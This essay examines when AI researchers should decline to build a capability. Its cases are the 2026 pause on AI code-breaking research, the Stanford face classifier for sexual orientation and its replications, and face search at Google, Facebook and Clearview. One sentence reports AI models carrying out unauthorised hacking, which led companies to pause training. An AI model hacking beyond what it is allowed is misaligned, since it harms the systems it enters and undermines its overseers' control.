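# When AI researchers should decline to build a capability at all

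## What it means to decline to build a capability

A capability is something a system or technique can do, such as naming a stranger from a photograph, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers sometimes decide not to build a capability they could build, or they build it and keep it to themselves, because they fear what other people would do with it. Physicists withheld results on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, and AI companies have held back face search, language models and, in late 2026, work on code-breaking. These decisions now have a track record, but it is hard to interpret because someone else could often have done the same work.

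Suppose a researcher could train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict from a few paragraphs of ordinary writing whether the writer has a psychiatric illness. A clinic could use it to reach patients early, but an employer could use it to quietly reject job applicants it flags. Research like this, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is usually called *dual use*. The researcher also believes a rival group has similar data and could build its own version within a year.

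### What each decision keeps from others

*Abstention* is a decision not to build a capability by people who are able to build it. It leaves a rival without a data set, a trained program, or an accuracy figure to prove that the idea works. *Paths Untaken* (Matthijs Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that states and inventors delayed or gave up, describes one example. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. People who had heard of the plan still knew the idea, but they had no weapon or test result to copy.

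Stopping midway differs from never starting because it leaves work behind. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, separate "non-development", an organisation's decision not to build a proposed system, from *abandonment*, a decision to stop building or using one. If the researcher quits after three months with a half-trained classifier that already beats chance, the files remain on a server and the students who worked on it know that it was going well. In engineering, nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned, according to Maas, over worries about risk and cost. Abandonment can also be partial. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its algorithm but kept the rest. Its customers lost the feature, but its competitors had already seen that a company could build and sell one.

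A *publication hold* comes later still, when the work is complete and the researchers keep the finding, the method or some detail unpublished. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, a rival AI company, disclosing that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings are dual use because defenders need to know about a flaw to replace the broken part, but attackers can exploit the same flaw. The companies are withholding their methods. However, they have told every rival that such weaknesses exist and that an AI model can help find them, which is more than rivals would have learned if the companies had abstained from the work.

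Publication holds can be short. Anthropic had other results that autumn on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that underlies much of the newer encryption. It shared them privately in November and published them on the last day of that month (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*).

With a *release hold*, the builders finish a system but withhold it from the public or limit who may use it. The researcher might describe the classifier and its accuracy in a journal but refuse to hand over the program. That stops the employer who has no programmers, but does little to stop the rival group, which can rebuild the classifier from the article. Under a publication hold without a release hold, the employer can buy the classifier, but the rival group has to work out how it was built.

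States can impose release holds too. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models before their release. The company that made such a model still has it, so the hold depends on the company's security. According to the same article, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' code-breaking work.

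Unlike all of these, a *moratorium*, an agreed or imposed halt to a kind of research for a set time or until some condition is met, usually binds more than one party. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of December 2026, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. Reuters relies on two anonymous sources, and VandeHei, writing a day earlier, thought it unclear whether every company had complied. That uncertainty matters more for a moratorium than for one laboratory's refusal, because each participant's willingness to wait depends partly on believing that the others are waiting.

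### Who can decline

A single person controls their own labour and what they say about it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research into training AI models, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed publicly backed some of what Coxon said, and that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the time. Employees have more leverage when they act together. That July, more than 1,300 people at the leading laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan counts this rising concern among the reasons both companies later took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised hacking by their models.

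A laboratory decides what its computers train, what its staff publish and what it sells, so when it declines to build a capability, it withholds far more than one employee can. It can also reverse that decision. Anthropic pledged in its safety charter to halt development of its models if it could not control the risks, but it removed the pledge in February 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

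Professions have influence over journals, reputations and careers, and through these they can sustain a *norm of restraint*, a shared expectation that members will not do certain work, with or without legal force. Geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate, may be an example. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists it among technologies that someone had a large incentive to pursue and did not. The paper puts the value forgone at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century, and includes scientists in its explanation of why nobody has gone ahead. A profession owns no computers and has few means of dealing with a *defector*, someone who does the work that the others have agreed, or are expected, not to do, especially one who does not care about its good opinion.

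Funders act by giving or withholding money. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended its ten-year Strategic Computing Initiative, which aimed to build "machines that think", and moved the funds to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Researchers were still free to seek support elsewhere.

States have the widest set of tools, including law, export licences and their own laboratories. Rules the NSA is considering would require government security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and give the agency a first look at significant findings. But in the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and failed, according to The Jerusalem Post. Its authority over researchers in other countries is even weaker, and Anthropic and OpenAI stress that American laboratories are not the only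 ones.

### Two opposed claims

Many people in the researcher's position would say that if they don't build the classifier, someone else will. They would argue that the rival will have it within a year, so by refusing they would give up a result and protect nobody for long. This is a claim about *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the work if the researcher declined.

People who argue that someone else will build the capability anyway often add that the someone else will be worse. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon described the same theory among Anthropic's staff. Replaceability alone suggests only that refusing is pointless, but a worse replacement would be a reason to hurry. Whether either argument excuses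 the person who builds is a separate moral question.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser applies the claim to code-breaking in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She argues that slowing legitimate research does not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use but objects to slowing discovery itself, so her position allows publication holds and rules out most abstention. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and has an interest in the field staying active, but Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which is good evidence for her view.

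The opposing claim is that refusals delay a technology and set norms. In code-breaking, a delay gives defenders more time to replace vulnerable encryption before attackers have the method. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards that don't share the weaknesses, and have brought the date for this forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The claim about norms is more speculative. One group's refusal may make the next group's easier to explain to its managers and funders, until going ahead needs a justification of its own.

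This claim has some historical support. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. He adds that people at the time often thought the technologies on his list were inevitable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues for at least considering refusal. Someone who fears that another party will build a machine that destroys humanity can try to build a safer one first, or can try to keep the dangerous one from being built at all, which Grace thought was an obvious option.

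Still, much of Maas's list has little to do with conscience. France abandoned its hovertrains because of conflicts of interest among the state elite, and bureaucratic infighting delayed the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. These cases count against the idea that technology advances on a fixed schedule, but they are weak evidence of what a worried researcher can achieve. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* is more relevant because it collects only cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology and passed it up over harms that would not have fallen directly on that actor. Maas is guarded about the prospects for restraint in AI. Past restraint came more easily where development was long and offered nothing profitable along the way, where one institution owned the technology, or where the public disliked it, and he finds these conditions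 weak or missing in AI.

The two claims conflict less than their supporters tend to suggest. Both could be true of the classifier if the rival builds it after a year and no employer has it until then. The value of that delay depends on how people use the time.

### Why the record is hard to read

Nobody observes what would have happened if the researcher had decided differently. If the researcher declines and the rival publishes eleven months later, the refusal may have delayed the rival even though it looks futile, because with a published method to copy the rival might have needed only three months. If no classifier ever appears, the refusal may have worked, or the idea may have been too poor for anyone else to pursue.

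The surviving records also underrepresent systems that were never built. Chappidi and Singh searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 systems that their makers or users had abandoned, less than 5 per cent of the entries. Of those 91, 77 had already gone into use, and only about 5 per cent ended at the proposal stage. A system that is never built causes no harm for journalists to report, so a repository of incidents will mostly miss it. Maas makes the same point about the history of weapons, in which the ones that states turned down are much less well known than the ones they built.

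Motives are no easier to determine. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 repository cases. When Chappidi and Singh surveyed practitioners, ethical concerns came up in only 3 of 17 cases (12 abandoned systems and 5 that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned), and technical difficulties in 14. The survey is small and its participants volunteered, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the apparent motives depend heavily on the source consulted. Public explanations can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation, but when the university dropped it, its spokesperson's public statement cited only maintenance costs as a factor. Maas describes the opposite error, in which later observers see that a state passed up a powerful technology and conclude that the technology could never have worked.

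Some systems come back after being halted, and a historian who stopped looking too early would have recorded these cases as refusals. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it.

Independent discovery is one of the few things that give an outsider some idea of what would have happened if a laboratory had declined to build a capability. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within the same few months, so if either had abstained, the delay before the other found them would probably have been short. The timing is weaker evidence about laboratories with less capable models. Knowing the gap between the two discoveries would help to estimate the delay, but the companies are keeping the exact timelines and methods secret.

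### Four questions to ask of every case

Refusals are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions of each. First, what exactly did the people involved decline to do? A publication hold and an abstention leave a rival in very different positions, even when newspapers call both a pause. Second, who else could have done the work? The answer should be particular groups with the skill, data and money, since "someone" is too vague to check. Third, how long was the delay? Often the best answer is a range, one end of which depends on a guess about how fast a rival would otherwise have moved. Fourth, what ended it? It may have been a defector, a change of mind, a new safeguard, or a condition the parties had set in advance.

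The answers are still incomplete for the code-breaking work of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to publish their methods, and if Reuters's sources are right, they and Google then also stopped the research. According to VandeHei, all three companies had made faster progress than they expected on the mathematics involved, so each had at least two capable rivals. The length of the delay is unknown. As of early December, the pause had not publicly ended, and the NSA was considering rules that could outlast it.

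## Inferring sexual orientation from faces

In September 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University released a draft paper reporting that a computer could often tell gay people from straight people from their photographs. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published the final version in 2018. Wang and Kosinski had considered withholding the result, but decided that gay people and lawmakers needed to know what widely available software could reveal. Gay rights groups replied that the paper itself was dangerous. The two researchers were in effect defending their classifier as a warning, and enough time has passed to compare that defence with what happened.

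### How the classifier worked

The photographs came from public profiles on an American dating website. Software found and cropped the face in each picture, and the researchers threw out pictures that showed several people, an unclear face or a face turned away from the camera. Workers hired online then removed anyone who did not look adult and white. This left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, with equal numbers of men and women and of gay and straight people, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. Wang and Kosinski labelled each person gay or straight based on the preference listed on the profile.

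They analysed the faces with VGG-Face, an existing network that researchers at the University of Oxford had trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. VGG-Face turns a face into a list of 4,096 numbers, and two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as the length of a nose.

Wang and Kosinski compressed each list to 500 numbers and fitted a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in statistics. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results into a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The computer chooses the weights that best fit the labelled examples. Howard (2017) explains in *Can Neural Nets Detect Sexual Orientation?* that the researchers fitted the weights ten times, each time using nine tenths of the data and scoring the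 remaining tenth, so they never tested the weights on the examples used to fit them.

With one photograph per person, the classifier scored 81 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. With five, it scored 91 and 83 per cent. People who looked at the same kind of picture scored 61 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women. The comparison is unfair to the human judges because, as Howard points out, they had seen no labelled examples first, while the classifier had learned from thousands.

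### What a score of 91 per cent means

These percentages measure how well the classifier tells apart two people, one gay and one straight. Given a gay man and a straight man chosen at random, it assigns the gay man the higher probability of being gay 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This measure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and Howard objects to Wang and Kosinski's use of the word "accuracy" for it. Police would not encounter suspects in pairs with exactly one gay man in each, so the AUC does not measure how often the classifier would be right about a suspect.

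In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang work through a more realistic hypothetical case, in which 70 of 1,000 men are gay. A classifier with a score of 91 per cent ranks all 1,000 by their probability of being gay, and someone then takes the men at the top of the list.

| Men taken from the top | Gay men among them | Gay men expected in a random pick | Straight men wrongly picked |
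|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 30 | 23 | 2.1 | 7 |
| 100 | 47 | 7 | 53 |

The list of 100 includes 53 straight men and misses 23 gay men, a total of 76 mistakes. Calling every man straight would make only 70 mistakes. Kosinski and Wang accept this objection but rightly say that raw accuracy is a poor measure when the group in question is small. Someone drawing up a list of men to watch would find almost seven times as many gay men with the classifier as by picking at random. But if a state punished everyone on the list, more than half of its victims would be straight.

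The example also assumes five photographs of each man and a classifier that works as well on the general public as it did on users of one dating site.

### Faces or grooming

Wang and Kosinski also reported that the gay men's faces were on average slightly more feminine than the straight men's, with narrower jaws and longer noses, and that the lesbians' faces were slightly more masculine than the straight women's. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, the idea that exposure to male hormones in the womb influences both the face and sexual orientation. In the draft, as KQED reported, they said the results gave "strong support" to the theory, but they insisted in a later note that the study was never about the origins of orientation.

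*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* offers a more mundane explanation. Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, who worked on machine learning at Google, and Alexander Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, suspected that the classifier was mostly picking up grooming. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their looks and habits. Men attracted only to women were 35 per cent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and among men under 31 the gap was 75 per cent. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, apparently more because of taste than eyesight. Lesbians used much less eyeshadow than straight women.

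They then built a classifier that needed no photographs. Its simplest version compares one lesbian with one straight woman. If only one of them wears eyeshadow, it guesses that she is straight, and otherwise it guesses at random. This rule is right 63 per cent of the time. Adding six more questions, on things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raises accuracy to 70 per cent, one point below the Stanford classifier's accuracy with a photograph. Guessing from height alone, which differs slightly between the two groups of women and has nothing to do with grooming, is right only 51 per cent of the time.

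The classifier scored over 70 per cent for men from the outline of the face alone, a result that Kosinski and Wang stress and that grooming does not obviously explain. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed it to camera angle. A photo taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they proposed that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above. They inferred this from the composite faces in the Stanford paper, in which the nostrils are more visible on the straight man than on the gay man, but they did not measure the angles.

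In *A Replication Study*, a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2019) collected 20,910 photographs of people from many countries, rebuilt two of the Stanford classifiers, and tested whether head angle, beards or glasses could explain their results. The main classifier scored 68 per cent for men and 77 per cent for women from a single photograph. Orientation correlated only weakly with head angle (the largest correlation was 0.16), but Leuner had already discarded pictures taken from a steep angle, so the weak correlation is little evidence about the effect of steep angles. The men's score hardly changed when Leuner balanced the sample so that beards were equally common among gay and straight men, or when Leuner did the same for glasses, so neither can be the whole explanation.

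Leuner also tested the classifiers on two portraits each of three people, who had made themselves look more stereotypically straight in one and more stereotypically gay in the other. The classifiers gave both portraits of each person the same label. Six photographs are weak evidence, and the labels could be consistent but wrong.

Another of Leuner's tests does more to undermine the biological explanation. Leuner shrank each face to a grid of five by five coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or jaw. A classifier trained on these grids scored 63 per cent for men and 72 per cent for women, about the same as one trained on the positions of the facial features. The outline of the face, which was among the best predictors in the Stanford study, was among the worst in Leuner's.

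Leuner's own scores may be too high, though. All the straight people's photographs came from one general dating site, while more than 90 per cent of the gay people's photographs that Leuner downloaded came from two sites for gay users only. Leuner mentions that websites may compress pictures differently and leave traces that a classifier can detect. If so, the classifier may have partly learned to tell the websites apart.

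Dawei Wang (2022) went further in a second replication, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covering more and more of each photograph until only a thin border of background was left. Wang could still classify people at better than chance, and could also do so from three numbers giving the brightness of the red, green and blue in the picture. Gay men on the dating site had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men.

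Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for the main claim, since both found that the photographs people choose for a dating profile contain some information about their orientation. But the studies greatly weakened the claim about facial structure.

The researchers say that the cause may not matter for privacy, because many choices about grooming are unconscious and a person cannot easily undo them. This is a good reply for people who live openly, but it is less convincing for the people most at risk, who are hiding their orientation from their families or the police. They may dress and pose like their straight neighbours, and none of these studies tested them. According to Thorpe's *AI Claims To Be Able To Tell Your Sexual Orientation*, Jim Halloran of GLAAD, an American gay rights organisation, said that the technology had recognised a pattern among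 some openly gay white people on dating sites who look similar. Even the study's test outside the dating site used Facebook users who publicly named a same-sex partner and had liked pages such as "I love being gay", and the score fell to 74 per cent.

Questions about the original data also remain unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on a reanalysis by anonymous critics who had downloaded the study's shared files. The original paper describes a partly random procedure for trimming the data. The critics ran it 5 million times on reshuffled data and never got the number of gay men or lesbians that the paper reports. After one reshuffle of a later version of the files, the classifier scored below 57 per cent. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis. A score that close to 50 could also come from a coding error that separated the faces from their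 labels, so it is too early to conclude that the original result was false. The two replications used other data, so problems with the Stanford data would not affect them.

### A warning or an advertisement

Wang and Kosinski defend the ethics of their work by saying they built nothing new. They combined free software, public photographs and textbook methods, and were alarmed to find that it worked. They argued that companies and governments already had the tools, so not publishing would have left only the public uninformed.

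Howard, who teaches machine learning, supports them on the technical point. The method is the first one in his introductory course, and a beginner who can program needs only high-school mathematics and about an hour of free study to use it. The computing power costs less than a dollar an hour. Howard thought many organisations had probably done something similar without publishing it.

Still, VGG-Face does not label anyone gay. Wang and Kosinski had to gather labelled photographs and fit the weights, so they did build a capability, though one that almost anybody else could have built. According to the code published with their data, they removed the positions of the facial features, added random noise and reordered the numbers describing each face to protect the people in the photographs. The reordering probably also makes it hard to train a classifier on the shared files and use it on a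 new face.

SBS's *LGBT+ groups call out study that says sexual orientation can be detected* reported that GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, another gay rights group, called the work "junk science" and said it threatened people's safety and privacy. These criticisms are hard to combine, because it is not obvious how a classifier that doesn't work can out anyone. Leuner summarises Todorov's answer, which is that even if software cannot read character from faces, talk of the possibility may encourage repressive governments to try. An official who believes in a bad classifier can still have people arrested. Leuner adds that the mere idea of such a system is enough to frighten the people it would target.

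On this view, the paper did harm by lending credibility to the idea that a face reveals character, which start-ups were already selling. A Stanford affiliation and a respected journal make a claim easier to believe, and *The Economist* put the study on its cover. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, Kosinski later said that software would soon measure intelligence, political views and criminal inclinations from faces too. Neither these claims nor the explanation based on prenatal hormones was necessary to warn people about privacy. Overstating what the classifier could do made the paper more useful to anyone selling such a product.

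Others had given the warning before Wang and Kosinski, whose study added an accuracy figure. Researchers showed in 2009 that a person's Facebook friendships could expose their sexual orientation. The sociologist Greggor Mattson, commenting under Gelman's post, said that gay artists and organisations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had already been studying the dangers of this technology.

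Several people checked the work before it appeared in print, but it is not clear that any of them was responsible for deciding whether publication would do more harm than good. Stanford's ethics board approved the research, and more than a dozen experts read the manuscript before formal peer review. After the outcry, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, took a further look. KQED reports that it did so to confirm the ethics board's vetting, given the sensitivity of the photographs. Ethics boards mainly protect the people whose data a study uses, rather than people a government might later scan with the same method.

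### What happened afterwards

Neither side has identified a government or company that has used a face classifier to pick out gay people. Kosinski and Wang cite press reports about surveillance in China and about a start-up that claimed to read personality from faces, along with several patents. These are good evidence that others were interested in reading traits from faces before the study came out, but a patent or a sales pitch doesn't show that anyone had a working classifier for orientation, or used one.

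The absence of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. A police force that used such a classifier would have strong reason to hide it, and the people it arrested might never learn why it had picked them. The classifier does not identify people, so a user would need a second tool, such as face search, to identify a stranger.

The people known to have rebuilt the classifier are academics who were responding to the paper. Leuner's master's thesis is dated November 2018, fourteen months after the draft. This can be read as supporting both sides. A master's student could do the work, so Wang and Kosinski were right that it took no special skill, and the student did it because their paper had drawn attention to it. If they had kept quiet, a government that already wanted such a classifier would probably have lost very little time, because the method is easy, but one that had never thought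 of it might have lost more.

The evidence that the warning protected anyone is no better. Kosinski and Wang's best example is a 2013 paper by Kosinski, which showed that Facebook "Likes" reveal intimate traits. They say that Facebook stopped making Likes public by default within weeks of its publication, and Howard thinks the paper was at least partly responsible. One company could fix that problem by changing a setting, but nobody can do the same for faces.

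Kosinski and Wang hoped that publication would let people take preventive measures, but it is hard to say what those would be. Dawei Wang found that masking or blurring a photograph does not reliably stop a model from inferring sexual orientation, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting people. Kosinski and Wang doubt that law or technology can protect everyone, and say that the safety of gay people will ultimately depend on tolerance and human rights. That may be true, but it was true before the study, and it does not give someone in a country that executes people for homosexuality any new way to protect themselves.

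### The paper on predicting criminality

A similar dispute in 2020 ended differently. Researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that they said could predict from a picture of a face whether someone was a criminal, and presented it as a tool to help the police. A large group of academics signed an open letter asking Springer Nature not to publish the paper about it, and Springer Nature did not. The publisher said it had already rejected the paper in peer review, so the letter may deserve less credit than it usually gets.

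The scientific objection to the Harrisburg work was stronger than in the Stanford case. People on a dating site state their own preference and have little reason to lie about it, but police and courts decide who is labeled a criminal, so a classifier trained on that label partly learns whom they choose to arrest and convict. If the police then use the classifier to decide whom to stop, they repeat their old choices with a computer's apparent authority behind them. The Harrisburg researchers also could not call their work a warning, because they were recommending the use that their critics feared.

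The idea was still available after the Harrisburg paper was kept out of print. In 2016, two computer scientists in China had posted a paper online that, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, claimed to identify criminals from government identity photographs with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. Anyone who wanted to try the method could start there. But without publication, the Harrisburg team could not show a police department that a scientific publisher had approved its work, and such approval may be the main selling point of a product that works badly.

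The protests against the Stanford study came too late to keep its method secret. The draft was already public and well known when GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign objected, so the journal could only have withheld its endorsement.

### The European ban

The European Union has since banned the use that Wang and Kosinski warned about. Its AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour, to infer their sexual orientation or sex life. The same clause, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces, covers race, political opinions, trade union membership and religious or philosophical beliefs. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, the date KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives for all the Act's prohibitions.

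The study may have contributed to the protection that Kosinski and Wang hoped for, which came seven years later, but nobody has shown how much. They say that lawmakers in the EU and the United States discussed Kosinski's work when considering privacy legislation. But European data protection law already gave special protection to information about sexual orientation, and the breadth of the new list suggests a more general worry about biometric sorting.

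The ban is also narrower than it sounds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. Two of these are that the system categorises people individually and that it uses their biometric data to infer one of the listed traits. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an illegal system that infers people's sexual orientation from their photographs and uses it to target advertisements. Estimating the make-up of a crowd without singling anyone out is allowed, and so is labelling lawfully acquired images, for instance to check that they represent different groups fairly.

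The scientific dispute matters for the law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, sorting people by their clothing, accessories or social media activity does not count as biometric categorisation. These classifiers seem to rely partly on glasses, the brightness of the picture and even the background, so a company could argue that its system analyses the photograph and not the body. A ban on systems designed to infer orientation also may not cover those that learn to do so by accident. Howard described how a marketing system might learn that certain photographs go with products aimed at gay customers, without its developers noticing.

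eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act does not apply to scientific research or to military and national security uses, though these exclusions should be read narrowly. A European university could therefore probably repeat the Stanford study and publish the method without breaking the Act, though it would also have to comply with data protection law. A company that sold the resulting classifier in Europe would be breaking the law. A security service in a country where homosexuality is a crime could use the published method to build its own classifier.

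## Face search: held back by Google and Facebook, built by Clearview

Wang and Kosinski's classifier guesses a trait of the person in a photograph, but face search can tell a user who the person is. A user can photograph a stranger on a train, upload the picture, and get links to web pages that show the same face, often with a name. Google had built such a system by 2011, and Facebook engineers had a working prototype in early 2017, but neither company sold its system. Clearview AI, a small start-up, then built its own and offered it to the police. This is the closest test AI has of what restraint achieves among competitors, because the companies that held back were among the best equipped in the world and reporters later traced what Clearview did.

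### How face search works

A face search company first scrapes the web, using a program that visits pages and copies their photographs. Other software finds each face, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, much as VGG-Face did in the Stanford study. The company stores this list, often called a faceprint, with the page's address.

When a user uploads a new picture, the same network produces a faceprint for it, and the computer looks for the stored faceprints nearest to it. One common measure is ordinary distance, extended from two or three dimensions to hundreds. For faceprints *a* and *b* with *n* numbers each, it is

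d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the system reports a match and gives the link. The name comes from the web page, so nobody has to label the faces by hand.

Identifying a face gets harder as the database grows. Software that wrongly matches two people once in every million comparisons will rarely make that mistake when it tags a photo by checking a face against a few hundred friends. The same software would return about 3,000 wrong matches when searching three billion photographs. A company could therefore have good photo tagging years before it had usable face search.

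### What Google and Facebook held back

In May 2011, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that a database of faces would cross the "creepy line" and that Google was unlikely to build one, but he predicted that some other company would, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). "We actually built that technology and we withheld it," he said at a conference on 31 May, in remarks quoted by Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* He added that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

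Google had already built the system, so this was a decision not to release it. Google kept the code and could still sell it later, and Schmidt had told every rival that such a system could be built.

Google's system did not work very well by later standards. According to the Star Tribune, Schmidt told an audience at the University of Minnesota that it took pictures of a room and tried to identify everyone there. He said it had a 50 per cent chance of identifying a person who faced the camera and had at least 13 pictures online. That would have been enough to alarm people, but police would also have needed to know how often it named the wrong person.

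Google's motives were mixed. ITPro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* describes the hold as a response to widespread criticism of how the company had handled privacy in earlier launches, to last until Google had tested the technology more thoroughly. A company protecting its reputation may change its mind once the criticism dies down.

An engineer named Leyvand wore Facebook's prototype device on his head. A New York Times article quoted in *On Technologies for Automatic Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2023) suggested that such a device could remind people of a colleague's name or help them find someone at a crowded conference. Six years later the company, by then called Meta, had not released it.

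Some of Facebook's leaders wanted to add face recognition to its products. Andrew Bosworth, who ran the hardware division, proposed this to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in about 2020, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook’s facial recognition decision spurred by regulation, privacy concerns*. In February 2021 Bosworth told staff that the company was checking whether the law would allow the feature in its planned smart glasses, MacRumors (2021) reported. He called it perhaps "the thorniest issue" and said it had clear benefits and clear risks. At an internal meeting that year, he also said that widespread access to it was something to debate with the public, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

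### Clearview and PimEyes

Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed Clearview, said the company had made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". Harvard's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*, an account of a talk she gave there, also reports her view that technology companies had all agreed nobody should build an app for identifying strangers, a norm of restraint that Clearview broke.

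Clearview's main engineer, Hoan Ton-That, had no background in the field. Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that Ton-That left college in Australia at 19, moved to Silicon Valley in 2007, and made Facebook quizzes, iPhone games and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's heads. Meanwhile, face recognition improved greatly, partly because people were posting photographs of themselves from many angles and tagging them with names, so researchers could train a network on a thousand pictures of the same person. Facebook and Google users uploaded many of these pictures, so the two companies helped make possible the product they were declining to sell.

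Clearview launched its app in 2017. It first approached hotels, property companies and billionaires, and had not set out to serve the police. A security executive at one property company, who had worked for the New York Police Department, introduced Clearview to the department. Officers could start a free trial with an email address, and they used the app in real cases before anyone independent had checked its accuracy. Clearview did not submit its algorithm to the US government's standards institute for testing until years later.

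The police already used face recognition to search mugshots and sometimes driving licence photographs, but Clearview's database also covered children, foreigners and people who had never had any contact with the police. Officers told Hill that Clearview worked better than their old software on people who wore hats or looked away from the camera. By January 2020, when she published her first article about the company, it had scraped some three billion photographs, and by its own count more than 600 police agencies had started using it.

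PimEyes sells face search to anyone. Hill demonstrated it at Harvard by uploading a picture of herself, and it found more than a dozen others, all of them of her. It then had 2.8 billion faces in its database and cost about $30 a month. The company was headquartered in the United Arab Emirates, with legal offices in the Caribbean and a boss who lived in Georgia, so a regulator would have had trouble fining it. But it does respond to publicity. After Hill wrote about the dangers of AI to children, PimEyes blocked searches for children's faces.

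### How long the delay was

The length of the delay depends on which two events one compares.

| From | To | Gap | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's withheld system, 2011 | Clearview's app, 2017 | About 6 years | Weak software and fewer photographs online |
| Free release of VGG-Face, 2015 | Clearview's app, 2017 | About 2 years | Time needed to scrape and build |
| Facebook's prototype, early 2017 | Clearview's app, 2017 | Less than a year | Little to explain |
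| Facebook's prototype, early 2017 | Face search in Meta's glasses, not on sale by December 2026 | More than 9 years | Lawsuits and bad publicity |

Six years overstates how long Google's restraint delayed face search. Even a start-up with no scruples would have struggled to build it in 2011, because it would have lacked the tagged photographs and a good enough neural network. Google could have sold its own system then, but it would have been much weaker than Clearview's app.

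Computing stopped being much of an obstacle once good networks were free. If a faceprint has 512 numbers and each takes four bytes, three billion faceprints need about six terabytes, which fits on a couple of ordinary hard drives. Copying billions of photographs and running a network on each one costs more than storing the results, but a small company evidently managed it.

Neural networks made face recognition far more accurate in the mid-2010s, so Google or Facebook might have sold something as good as Clearview's app two or three years before Clearview did. Their restraint may have delayed good face search by roughly that long, though the delay could be close to zero, since large companies also take time to turn prototypes into products. None of the largest companies has yet put face search into an ordinary consumer product, so that delay is already much longer.

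### Fines, lawsuits and police sales

After Hill's article, privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia investigated Clearview and found that it had broken the law by collecting people's faces without their consent, and some fined it. When Hendrix interviewed Hill in 2023, Clearview had paid none of the fines and still had those countries' citizens in its database, which had grown to 30 billion faces. But it had stopped doing business in Europe, where several agencies had tried the app.

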